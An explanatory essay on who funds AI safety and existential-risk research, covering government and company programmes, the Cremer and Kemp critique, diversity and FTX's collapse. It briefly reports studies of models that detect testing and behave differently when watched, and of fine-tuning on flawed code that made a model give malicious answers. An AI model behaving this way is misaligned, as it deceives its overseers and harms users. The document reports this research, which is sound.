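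By June 2024 the NSF had announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, roughly the amount planned for one of the two years. Many concern robots, vehicles or power grids. A team at the University of Virginia, for example, creates rare but realistic traffic situations that make driving software fail, so that engineers can correct it. Such work could save lives, but faulty cars do not threaten human survival. A Harvard project on whether generative AI will stray from its intended behaviour, in the near and the long term, is closer to Bostrom's concerns. The other projects partly support his warning that new money would tend to go to familiar questions.

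The NSF has since archived the programme. It covered only the budget years 2023 and 2024, which shows how briefly a public agency may support a subject. Given those dates, its end is not evidence of a cut, although in 2025 the White House proposed cutting the agency's whole budget by more than half.

A possible successor is AI Forge, a programme with a military purpose. In July 2025 the American government's AI Action Plan called for research on interpretability (working out how an AI system arrives at its outputs), on control (preventing harm even from a system that tries to cause it) and on resistance to attack. DARPA, the research agency of the American military, held a workshop with eight leading AI companies in January 2026 and developed AI Forge with the NSF (DARPA, 2026). According to Govly's *DARPA AI Forge Program* (2026), projects are expected to receive $750,000 to $3 million each,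 for up to one year. In late August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects. Interpretability methods would help prevent loss of control whoever funded them, so the programme's military purpose matters less than whether it pays out the money.

### How the Alignment Project works

In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, launched the Alignment Project, the largest recent competition for alignment research. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the initial fund at over £15 million, from a coalition that included Canadian public bodies, the AI company Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's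 *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

Universities, non-profits, start-ups and independent teams anywhere in the world could apply for between £50,000 and £1 million. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host institution, so most doctoral students could take part but not lead. The money covered salaries, software licences, travel and some overheads. Amazon also offered up to £5 million of cloud computing for experiments "beyond typical academic reach". Instead of a grant, start-ups could receive investment in exchange for shares.

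Applicants first sent an expression of interest, which AISI staff judged on relevance, feasibility, novelty, practical usefulness and the team's ability to deliver it. Shortlisted applicants then had about four weeks to improve their proposals with an AISI researcher. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that this researcher does not sit on the final panel, to avoid advocacy for proposals they helped to shape. However, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, each funder can also score applications by its own criteria. An AI company in the coalition could therefore influence which outside research on AI gets its money.

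The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* says the institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The winners work in eight countries. The success rate, about 7 per cent, is half the rate Bromham and colleagues calculated for the most interdisciplinary proposals in Australia, but as in 2015, the first stage took little effort to enter.

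The shortlist gives a better idea of how much good work went unfunded. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* states that over £27 million went to the winners, an average of about £450,000. At that average, funding the 41 unsuccessful finalists would have cost another £18 million. Some of them presumably weren't good enough, and AISI may have rejected good proposals earlier because it couldn't afford a longer shortlist, so the figure is very rough. Even so, AISI found several times as much work worth funding as the Future of Life Institute had ten years earlier, in 2015, when about $7 million was enough to fund every proposal its panel considered strong.

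#### What the winners study

Successful applicants came from Yale, MIT, Stanford, Toronto and Alberta, among other universities. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead a project on the rules and incentives around AI systems. They will study, for instance, what changes when designers can make a system forget, which an employer cannot do with a human worker. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes a plan by Benjamin Van Roy, a professor of management science and engineering, to build a mathematical model of how training could produce a system that poses a catastrophic risk. His project directly addresses the danger that Bostrom wanted universities to study.

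*CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports four Canadian awards of $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta will use one to try to measure failures so rare that ordinary testing misses them. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous help in one conversation in a million. A test of 10,000 conversations would have a 99 per cent chance of finding no failures, but 100 million conversations a day would produce about 100 failures daily.

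Statisticians have tools for estimating rare events in other fields. One is to divide the event into a chain of less unusual steps. If three steps must all happen, and each has a one in a hundred chance once the previous one has occurred, the probability of the whole chain is

10^−2 × 10^−2 × 10^−2 = 10^−6.

Testing each step a few thousand times can give a usable estimate, whereas direct testing would need millions of conversations. The steps are hard to find for a language model because nobody knows in advance which conversations lead towards a failure.

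AISI also funds research institutes outside universities. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, will employ five full-time researchers for two years to study whether models can detect that they are being tested and behave differently when they do (ELLIS Institute, 2026). LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, also won funding. Bengio sits on the project's advisory board. AISI told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest, but as in 2015, some of the funder's advisers are also its grantees.

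#### Grants shorter than a doctorate

AISI recommended lengths of four to six months for projects it funds directly and six to 24 months for the programme as a whole. It will pay for the part of a doctorate that falls within a project, but not for all four years. It normally pays monthly in arrears, so the university has to pay salaries before it is reimbursed. The agreement ends if the lead researcher moves to another university. Applicants complained that they could not recruit anyone within two weeks of a decision, and AISI agreed to let them add hiring time to their schedules.

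These terms suit a professor who already has staff, but they work less well for a new subject, where someone has to train the next researchers. CHAI's five-year grants were better for that. Planning is also difficult. In February 2026 the British government said a second round would open that summer, but by August the UK AI Security Institute had closed applications and thought a similar programme unlikely in 2026.

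The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) expects to offer other academic grants. It has made smaller ones before, including 20 awards of up to £200,000 for work on protecting infrastructure and society from AI failures. Its *Strengthening AI resilience* says more than 300 applicants competed for the 20 awards.

### Safety's share of AI research

Bostrom compared the amount of research on human extinction with the amount on dung beetles, but AI safety research is better compared with AI research as a whole. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that about 2 per cent of AI papers published between 2017 and 2022 concerned safety. That came to roughly 30,000 papers, or 5,000 a year, which is over thirty times the yearly output on existential and global catastrophic risk that Jehn and colleagues found.

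Most of the difference comes from the definition. The Georgetown researchers counted work on making AI systems reliable or their decisions understandable, whether or not it was meant to prevent a catastrophe. The Virginia project on driving software would probably qualify. The share of papers about losing control of an advanced system must be well below 2 per cent.

The team used software to classify the papers because there were more than a million, too many to read. This method is less reliable for rare categories. If only 1 per cent of the papers concerned safety, and the software identified all of these but also mislabelled one in a hundred of the others as safety papers, the measured share would be about 2 per cent. The software could also miss papers that don't use the usual vocabulary, as the phrase counts did. The count ends in 2022, before much of the recent money arrived, and leaves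 out research that companies publish only on their websites.

### University grants and company money

| Programme | Sum | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's grants to CHAI | $17.7 million | One centre at Berkeley |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $10.9 million announced | 11 projects |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Teams in and outside universities |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | 60 projects |
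| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Universities, companies and non-profits |

The largest sum comes from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which pays for speculative research. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) says that one part of ARIA's programme supports nine teams working on mathematical guarantees of safety, and that Oxford leads two major projects. The smallest fund with several backers, the AI Safety Fund, dates from late 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes it as a joint effort by leading AI developers and philanthropists, and names the universities of Illinois and Toronto among the recipients.

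Governments have become a serious alternative to Open Philanthropy, the donor that once dominated the field. *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, estimates that Open Philanthropy funded about $12 million of technical alignment work in 2024. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is its main funder.

The programmes in the table total about $150 million over a decade. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in American AI companies at $109 billion in 2024 alone, or about $300 million a day, so the table's total equals about half a day of investment at that year's rate. Investment has risen a great deal since then. This comparison has similar limits to Ord's with ice cream. Investors' money goes mainly into computers and products, the table omits many grants, and the companies have safety researchers of their own. The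 size of an industry also does not determine how much safety research would be useful. The 41 unsuccessful finalists are more direct evidence of a shortage, though of a far smaller one than the ratio suggests.

### Models, computers and people

Money removes only some of the obstacles. Most academics can send questions to a leading company's model and read its answers, as any customer can. To find out why it gave those answers, they need its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, but companies keep the weights of their best models secret. Researchers can examine models whose weights are public, but these may lack flaws that appear only in the most capable systems.

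University researchers also lack computing power. Stanford's AI Index estimated that the computing used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost about $78 million. Amazon's £5 million, which 60 projects share, would have paid for less than a tenth of that. Van Roy's mathematics does not need a huge computer. The shortage matters more for the Stanford physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, who want to change how training works. Their method is meant to make it easier to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. It could work on a small model but fail on a large one, so they plan to test it at a larger scale.

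Experienced researchers are leaving as well. After eight years as a professor, Dragan moved to alignment work at Google DeepMind. She said she was making the move because AI systems had become more capable. Jan Leike, formerly at Bostrom's institute, and Samuel Bowman, from New York University, lead safety teams at Anthropic. AISI has hired more than 100 technical staff, some of them from Oxford, and offers them priority access to leading models.

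Researchers who leave universities in this way keep working on AI safety, often with better equipment, so their departure is not necessarily a loss to the field. But companies and government institutes do not award doctorates, so if too many professors leave, there will be fewer people to train the researchers that universities, companies and institutes all want to hire.

### Whether companies and governments do it better

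These advantages suggest that a funder should leave the subject to company and government laboratories. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists 13 teams at Anthropic alone, on subjects from interpretability to the social effects of AI. In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers published a study that traced some of the steps one of the company's models took to reach its answers. They found, for example, that the model chose rhyming words before writing the line that led up to them. No university could have done this study with that model, because the work required the model's weights. A company can also apply a discovery to its next product without persuading anyone outside.

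Companies have less reason to study problems that won't affect a product soon. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) justifies its programme by saying that many important questions for national security are "not the primary focus of private industry". DARPA has an interest in making this case for its own programme, and its concern is defence, but companies also have less reason to study dangers that may be years away.

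OpenAI argues for outside research that is "uncorrelated" with its own, since nobody yet knows which approaches will last. Ord and his co-authors had recommended independent safety arguments for particle colliders on similar grounds. Researchers who share an employer, a model and a set of assumptions may well make the same mistake. The argument is sound, even though OpenAI's £5.6 million is small for a company of its size and brings it good publicity.

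A 2025 discovery shows how the two kinds of laboratory can depend on each other. Owain Evans, whom the Future of Life Institute had funded at Oxford ten years earlier, was by then at a small non-profit. He, Jan Betley and colleagues, some of them at universities in London, Warsaw and Toronto, further trained an OpenAI model on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, about a fifth of the time on a selected set, an effect they called emergent misalignment. For the training, they needed only a service that OpenAI sold to any customer.

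OpenAI's researchers followed up on the finding within months. They identified a pattern of activity inside the model that accompanied the bad behaviour, and could strengthen or weaken the behaviour by adjusting the pattern. Researchers without access to OpenAI's weights found something similar in a smaller public model, but only OpenAI could check for it in its own model.

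## The dispute over donors, methods and membership of the field

Some of the harshest critics of research on human extinction have worked at its best-known centres. Carla Zoe Cremer was at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Luke Kemp was at CSER when they published *Democratising Risk*, a long critique of their own field, in December 2021. They call the study of global catastrophes vital, but object that one unusual moral outlook dominates it and that a few rich donors who seem to share this outlook pay for much of the work.

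### A moral outlook inside a definition

Cremer and Kemp call this outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and say it combines three beliefs. Transhumanists believe that enhanced or digital beings could live far better lives than ours. Total utilitarians want the most total well-being, so they count every additional happy life as a gain. Strong longtermists believe that, in at least some situations, we ought to choose whatever we expect to be best for the far future. People who hold all three beliefs will see it as an immense loss if humanity never fills space with happy descendants.

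The outlook is clearest in Bostrom's 2013 paper, which lists four kinds of existential catastrophe, all of which refer to "technological maturity". This is roughly the point at which a civilisation has as much productive power and control over nature as it can ever get. Humanity could fail to reach it by dying out or by surviving without ever getting there. A nuclear war that kills everyone is therefore an existential catastrophe, and so are a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would equate the two.

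Bostrom's maxipok rule treats all existential catastrophes alike, since its only aim is to avoid them. This weakens the reply a defender could make, that two outcomes in one category needn't be equally bad.

Ord's definition leaves out technological maturity. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and suggests that people first make the world safe and then take their time to decide what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp think this is circular, because nobody can protect a potential without some idea of what it is. For example, Ord counts a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe, but they think that judgment depends on one's values. One reader replied that nearly half of all children died in societies without industry, and that this is reason enough to call such a future abhorrent.

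Cremer and Kemp accept that people with very different values can agree that extinction is bad. They therefore want researchers to study how humanity might die out separately from why that would be bad and which futures are best. Much of the field could do this easily, because counting past eruptions or comparing emergency foods requires no opinion about posthumans. Separating these questions is harder for a funder, who has to choose between a project against a disaster that might kill 80 per cent of humanity and one against a less likely disaster that might kill everyone.

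As evidence that the outlook is unrepresentative, they cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers were consequentialists, a group that includes utilitarians. They admit that an unpopular view may be right, but think it dangerous to rely on a single view while nobody knows which is right. Their evidence that the outlook dominates the field is weaker. By May 2021 Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 had 1,046 citations between them, while a 2018 paper with a different framework had 24, but that paper had been out for only three years. Jehn and colleagues say the field began with philosophical discussions and gradually expanded into more specific topics such as food. The charge therefore fits the field's founding texts better than most of what its members now publish.

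### Objections to the methods

Many authors in the field take hazards one at a time and ask whether each could kill everyone. Cremer and Kemp think this method gives the most weight to the least understood hazards. Researchers have a lot of data on climate change, so they can see how hard it would be for warming alone to kill everyone. They have little evidence about future AI systems that could contradict a scenario ending in extinction.

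They would rather ask how much something adds to the overall chance of extinction, given how exposed and vulnerable societies are and how they might respond. One of their examples is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles don't seem to threaten humanity directly, but if a war or a solar flare stopped the spraying for long enough, the warming it had masked would arrive very quickly, on top of the first disaster. Kemp applied this approach to climate change in 2022. The approach is more realistic than a list of hazards, but each step leading to extinction needs its own estimate, and many of these would be guesses too.

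Cremer and Kemp also worry that the field's advice could do harm. In a 2019 paper on technologies that might let small groups destroy civilisation, Bostrom discussed constant surveillance of everyone, with cameras and microphones in a device he called a "freedom tag". He presented this as what it might take to survive if such a technology were invented. Cremer and Kemp fear that a government would adopt the surveillance even if no such technology had been invented. Governments have often kept emergency powers after the emergency ended. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters which found more deaths where leaders had more such powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster.

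Critics argue that stopping a dangerous technology would be simpler, and that the field dismisses the idea too quickly. After the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon over enemy supply routes in Vietnam, a 1976 treaty banned the military use of weather modification, and research on it seems to have declined. This shows that a ban can work. But weather modification had never been a very useful weapon, so armies may have lost little by giving it up, and a ban on advanced AI would require a greater sacrifice.

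As their main remedy, Cremer and Kemp propose that citizens' assemblies discuss the field's policy recommendations and that ordinary people approve them, because they would have to live with the results. This is hard to dispute for a measure like surveillance, but it is less clear that the public should also decide what to research. Cremer and Kemp point out that citizens strongly support action on climate change and often want more caution than their governments do. But the Americans whom Coleman and colleagues surveyed ranked preventing extinction low, so a vote might leave the field with less money than it has now. Future generations also can't vote, and one critic accused Cremer and Kemp of ignoring this problem.

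### What the donors paid for

By Cremer and Kemp's count, Open Philanthropy had given $332 million for work on global catastrophic risks by 1 December 2021: $196 million for risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million for other risks. Not all of this work concerned threats to humanity's survival. The other donors they name are Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, who became rich through cryptocurrency and backed a $25 million programme on AI safety at the Future of Life Institute. Some donors also had formal roles in the field's centres, as Tallinn and Musk did at CSER.

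Effective altruism may contribute to this concentration by making giving easy. In MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* (2022), David Callahan, who edits a publication about philanthropy, calls it "an off-the-shelf methodology" for donors. Effective altruist organisations recommend charities and run funds that choose for the donor, so donors who have never met can end up supporting the same few institutes.

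None of this proves that donors influence what researchers conclude. Open Philanthropy helped fund both the Oxford institute where David Thorstad wrote his objections to Bostrom's arithmetic and the institute that employed Cremer. Funding alone doesn't determine which topics researchers study either, since they publish almost as much on climate change as on AI. But donors can affect research without asking for anything if researchers avoid conclusions they expect a donor to dislike.

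### Pressure before publication

According to Cremer, this nearly happened to the paper itself. She described its history in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The published text was version 28. It had more than 20 reviewers, and she and Kemp chose about half of them because they expected them to disagree. She writes that the two of them lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the dispute. Some reviewers, often senior scholars, told them privately that criticizing central figures could end their funding, and some tried to stop the paper from appearing. She adds, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted." Other people thanked them privately but said they wouldn't have dared to write it.

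Several funders replied in the thread. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, offered to pay for more criticism of this kind and asked for suggestions by the end of January. Another grantmaker wrote that the paper would not count against its authors or their institutes in any decision he made. Someone from Open Philanthropy said whoever had warned the authors did not speak for the foundation.

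Cremer's post is good evidence that people were afraid, but not that any funder would have retaliated. She gives no names and does not say how people tried to stop the paper. One commenter asked whether the threat was real or imagined, and nobody outside the dispute can tell. The funders' assurances don't resolve the question either, because a researcher who turns down a risky topic never finds out how funders would have reacted. Kemp, at least, kept his connection with CSER, and in 2024 his colleague SJ Beard and a co-editor reprinted the paper in *An Anthology of Global Risk*.

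Some readers also thought that the paper covered too much and often made claims without arguing for them, for instance when it rejected the idea of developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. One of them added that funders would be right to stop supporting people who consistently argue badly. Others objected that the funders would then be judging attacks on their own beliefs.

Another commenter asked whether an animal charity may prefer applicants who care about animals. It surely may, just as a donor worried about extinction may fund only research on extinction. But if the donor also wants a particular answer, and only researchers who find the danger large get their grants renewed, their agreement is very weak evidence about the danger. Outside reviewers and funders with no stake in the answer, such as the Leverhulme Trust, help reduce this problem.

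### Who belongs to the field

Sundaram, Maas and Beard (2022) turned many of these complaints into a list of questions in *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies*. They ask how scholars should choose which risks to study, why those risks should come before other global problems, and which approaches are possible. They also ask whether the field can become a coherent science, how it should seek influence, how diverse it is, and how its members should discuss all this as it grows. They explain why people might answer differently but offer no definitive answers.

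In their survey, Jehn and colleagues found that about 75 per cent of authors on existential and global catastrophic risk are men, and that none of the ten most prolific is a woman. In research on emergency food about 85 per cent are men, and only the clusters on pandemics and biotechnology come close to an even split. They used a program to infer each author's gender from the first name, so the figures are approximate. Kemp and Sundaram, who co-wrote the survey, had criticised the field before, but this can hardly have affected an automated count.

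In 2013 Vincent Larivière and colleagues found that women accounted for just under 30 per cent of authorships across all disciplines, so a share of 25 per cent is low but not unusual. If each of the top ten places went to a man with a probability of 75 per cent, all ten would go to men about 6 per cent of the time (0.75^10 ≈ 0.06). With the 85 per cent male share found in food research, where many of the ten work, it would be about 20 per cent. An all-male top ten could therefore come about without any barrier beyond those that already keep women's overall share low.

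*Diversity and Inclusion in Existential Risk Studies*, by Beard and Levy, describes what it is like to work in the field, which counts can't show. Beard and Levy ran a survey and in-depth interviews with researchers and other staff. They report many different experiences of exclusion, and say that few researchers feel confident about dealing with the subject. CSER puts the number of interviews at a dozen, which is enough to show that the problem exists but not how common it is. CSER's director at the time, Matthew Connelly, said the project showed "we have work to do".

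Eighteen researchers made a broader appeal in August 2023, after a workshop that the Oxford and Cambridge centres had held that May. They wrote in *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman 2023) that the power to support different approaches should not lie with "a few actors and funders". They wanted more anthropologists, political scientists and archaeologists in the field, and more people from outside the United States and northern Europe. They accepted that this would take more time and lead to more conflict.

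One reader complained that the statement named no specific view that deserved more attention. Another pointed out that the field's members are overwhelmingly left-wing and asked how it might attract conservatives. Futerman suggested using the ideas of Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century conservative, to argue for preventing extinction, but thought left and right were too simple to describe political variety. The exchange shows how hard it is to agree on what diversity means, since a field could recruit more women and more Africans without becoming more politically diverse.

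### Stanford's course and its student groups

The signatories included Paul Edwards, a historian of science and technology who directed the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. He had started it with Stephen Luby, a professor of medicine who studies infectious diseases. Both already had posts at Stanford, where they had earlier designed a first-year course called "Preventing Human Extinction", which covers pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and AI.

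In July 2023 the *Washington Post* made Stanford the main example in a report on how elite universities had become preoccupied with an AI apocalypse. It reported that Open Philanthropy had given Edwards and Luby more than $1.5 million to launch the initiative, which paid for student research, held a yearly conference and sponsored a student group on AI safety. Edwards had expected his students to worry about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but he found that some cared more about an AI system that might wipe out humanity.

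The foundation also supported dozens of similar groups at other universities. Its fellowship for student organisers paid up to $80,000 a year, more than most American doctoral students earn, and a group could get up to $100,000 for expenses. Students can form a club without any faculty's consent, and nobody at the university has to approve what its members read.

Critics told the newspaper that the movement was unscientific and was drawing talented students towards a speculative danger. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, answered that the foundation had chosen these risks because others were neglecting them, partly because the risks seemed speculative. He said pandemics had also seemed theoretical until COVID-19. His answer explains why a donor might pay for research on AI risk, but not why it should pay undergraduates so much to recruit other undergraduates. The high pay makes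 it hard to tell how much of the interest on campus would exist without it. It does not show that the students' concern was insincere, and the course also taught three dangers besides AI.

### Whether extinction research distracts from present harms

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's work on AI ethics, complained in the same report that talk of extinction had taken over the discussion of AI. She and others argue that companies already use AI systems that discriminate against people or invade their privacy, and that focusing on a distant catastrophe gives politicians and companies an excuse to ignore these harms. Levine replied that biased systems and uncontrollable ones have the same root, because neither does what its designers intended.

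Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of this charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms, which concerned people more throughout. This is good evidence that the public can worry about both, but weaker evidence that editors, officials and funders can attend to both, because they have limited space, staff or money.

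A British government decision fits the critics' charge better, because officials did drop one subject in favour of another. When the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, and not on bias or freedom of speech. However, the risks it chose include cyberattacks and crime, which are also present harms, so the influence of extinction researchers can't fully explain the change.

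Whether work on extinction risk takes money from other causes depends on whose money it is. A foundation that spends a million dollars on AI safety can't spend the same million on malaria nets, and followers of Bostrom make that choice deliberately. He warned against spending on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy", which in his view can include work on disasters that humanity would survive. Worldwide spending on reducing existential risk is small, however. On the figures Ord used, moving all of it to climate change would have raised climate spending by only 0.025 per cent. The same money would make a real difference to research on AI's present harms, which is a much smaller field.

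More recent critics argue that the wrong precautions could do damage. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that restricting powerful AI to a few companies, for fear of losing control of it, would concentrate power and make society less resilient. By contrast, the Lancet Commission put malicious AI and obesity on the same list of threats in October 2026, as if there were no need to choose between long-term and present dangers. Both positions can be right, because a health ministry can prepare for both kinds of threat, while a law that restricts who may build AI has to weigh one danger against another.

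### The collapse of FTX

The risk of depending on a few donors became real in November 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's company FTX went bankrupt. Its charitable arm, the Future Fund, had opened that February and planned to give away at least $100 million within a year. MacAskill and other Oxford longtermists advised it. The fund's staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy and said they probably could not honour many of their grants.

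Most of the largest known sums had gone to organisations outside universities, so universities were less exposed than the effective altruism movement. Crary (2023), a critic of the movement, lists commitments of $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. MacAskill had a role in both organisations.

The clearest university case is again at Stanford, where both of Bankman-Fried's parents taught law. In September 2023 FTX's new managers sued them, alleging among other things that more than $5.5 million of the company's money had gone to the university. Stanford said it had received the gifts mainly for research on pandemics and their prevention, and would return all of the money. American law allows the administrators of a bankrupt company to reclaim some of the gifts it made in the two years before its bankruptcy. Stanford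 is rich enough to repay such a sum easily, but a small centre that had already spent the money on salaries could not.

The collapse affected other projects indirectly. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in this area in the same month, because its own assets had shrunk and the Future Fund's applicants now had no other funder. The pause was short, and by February 2023 the foundation was funding the Global Priorities Institute again. Neither of the two Oxford institutes that later closed named FTX as the cause.
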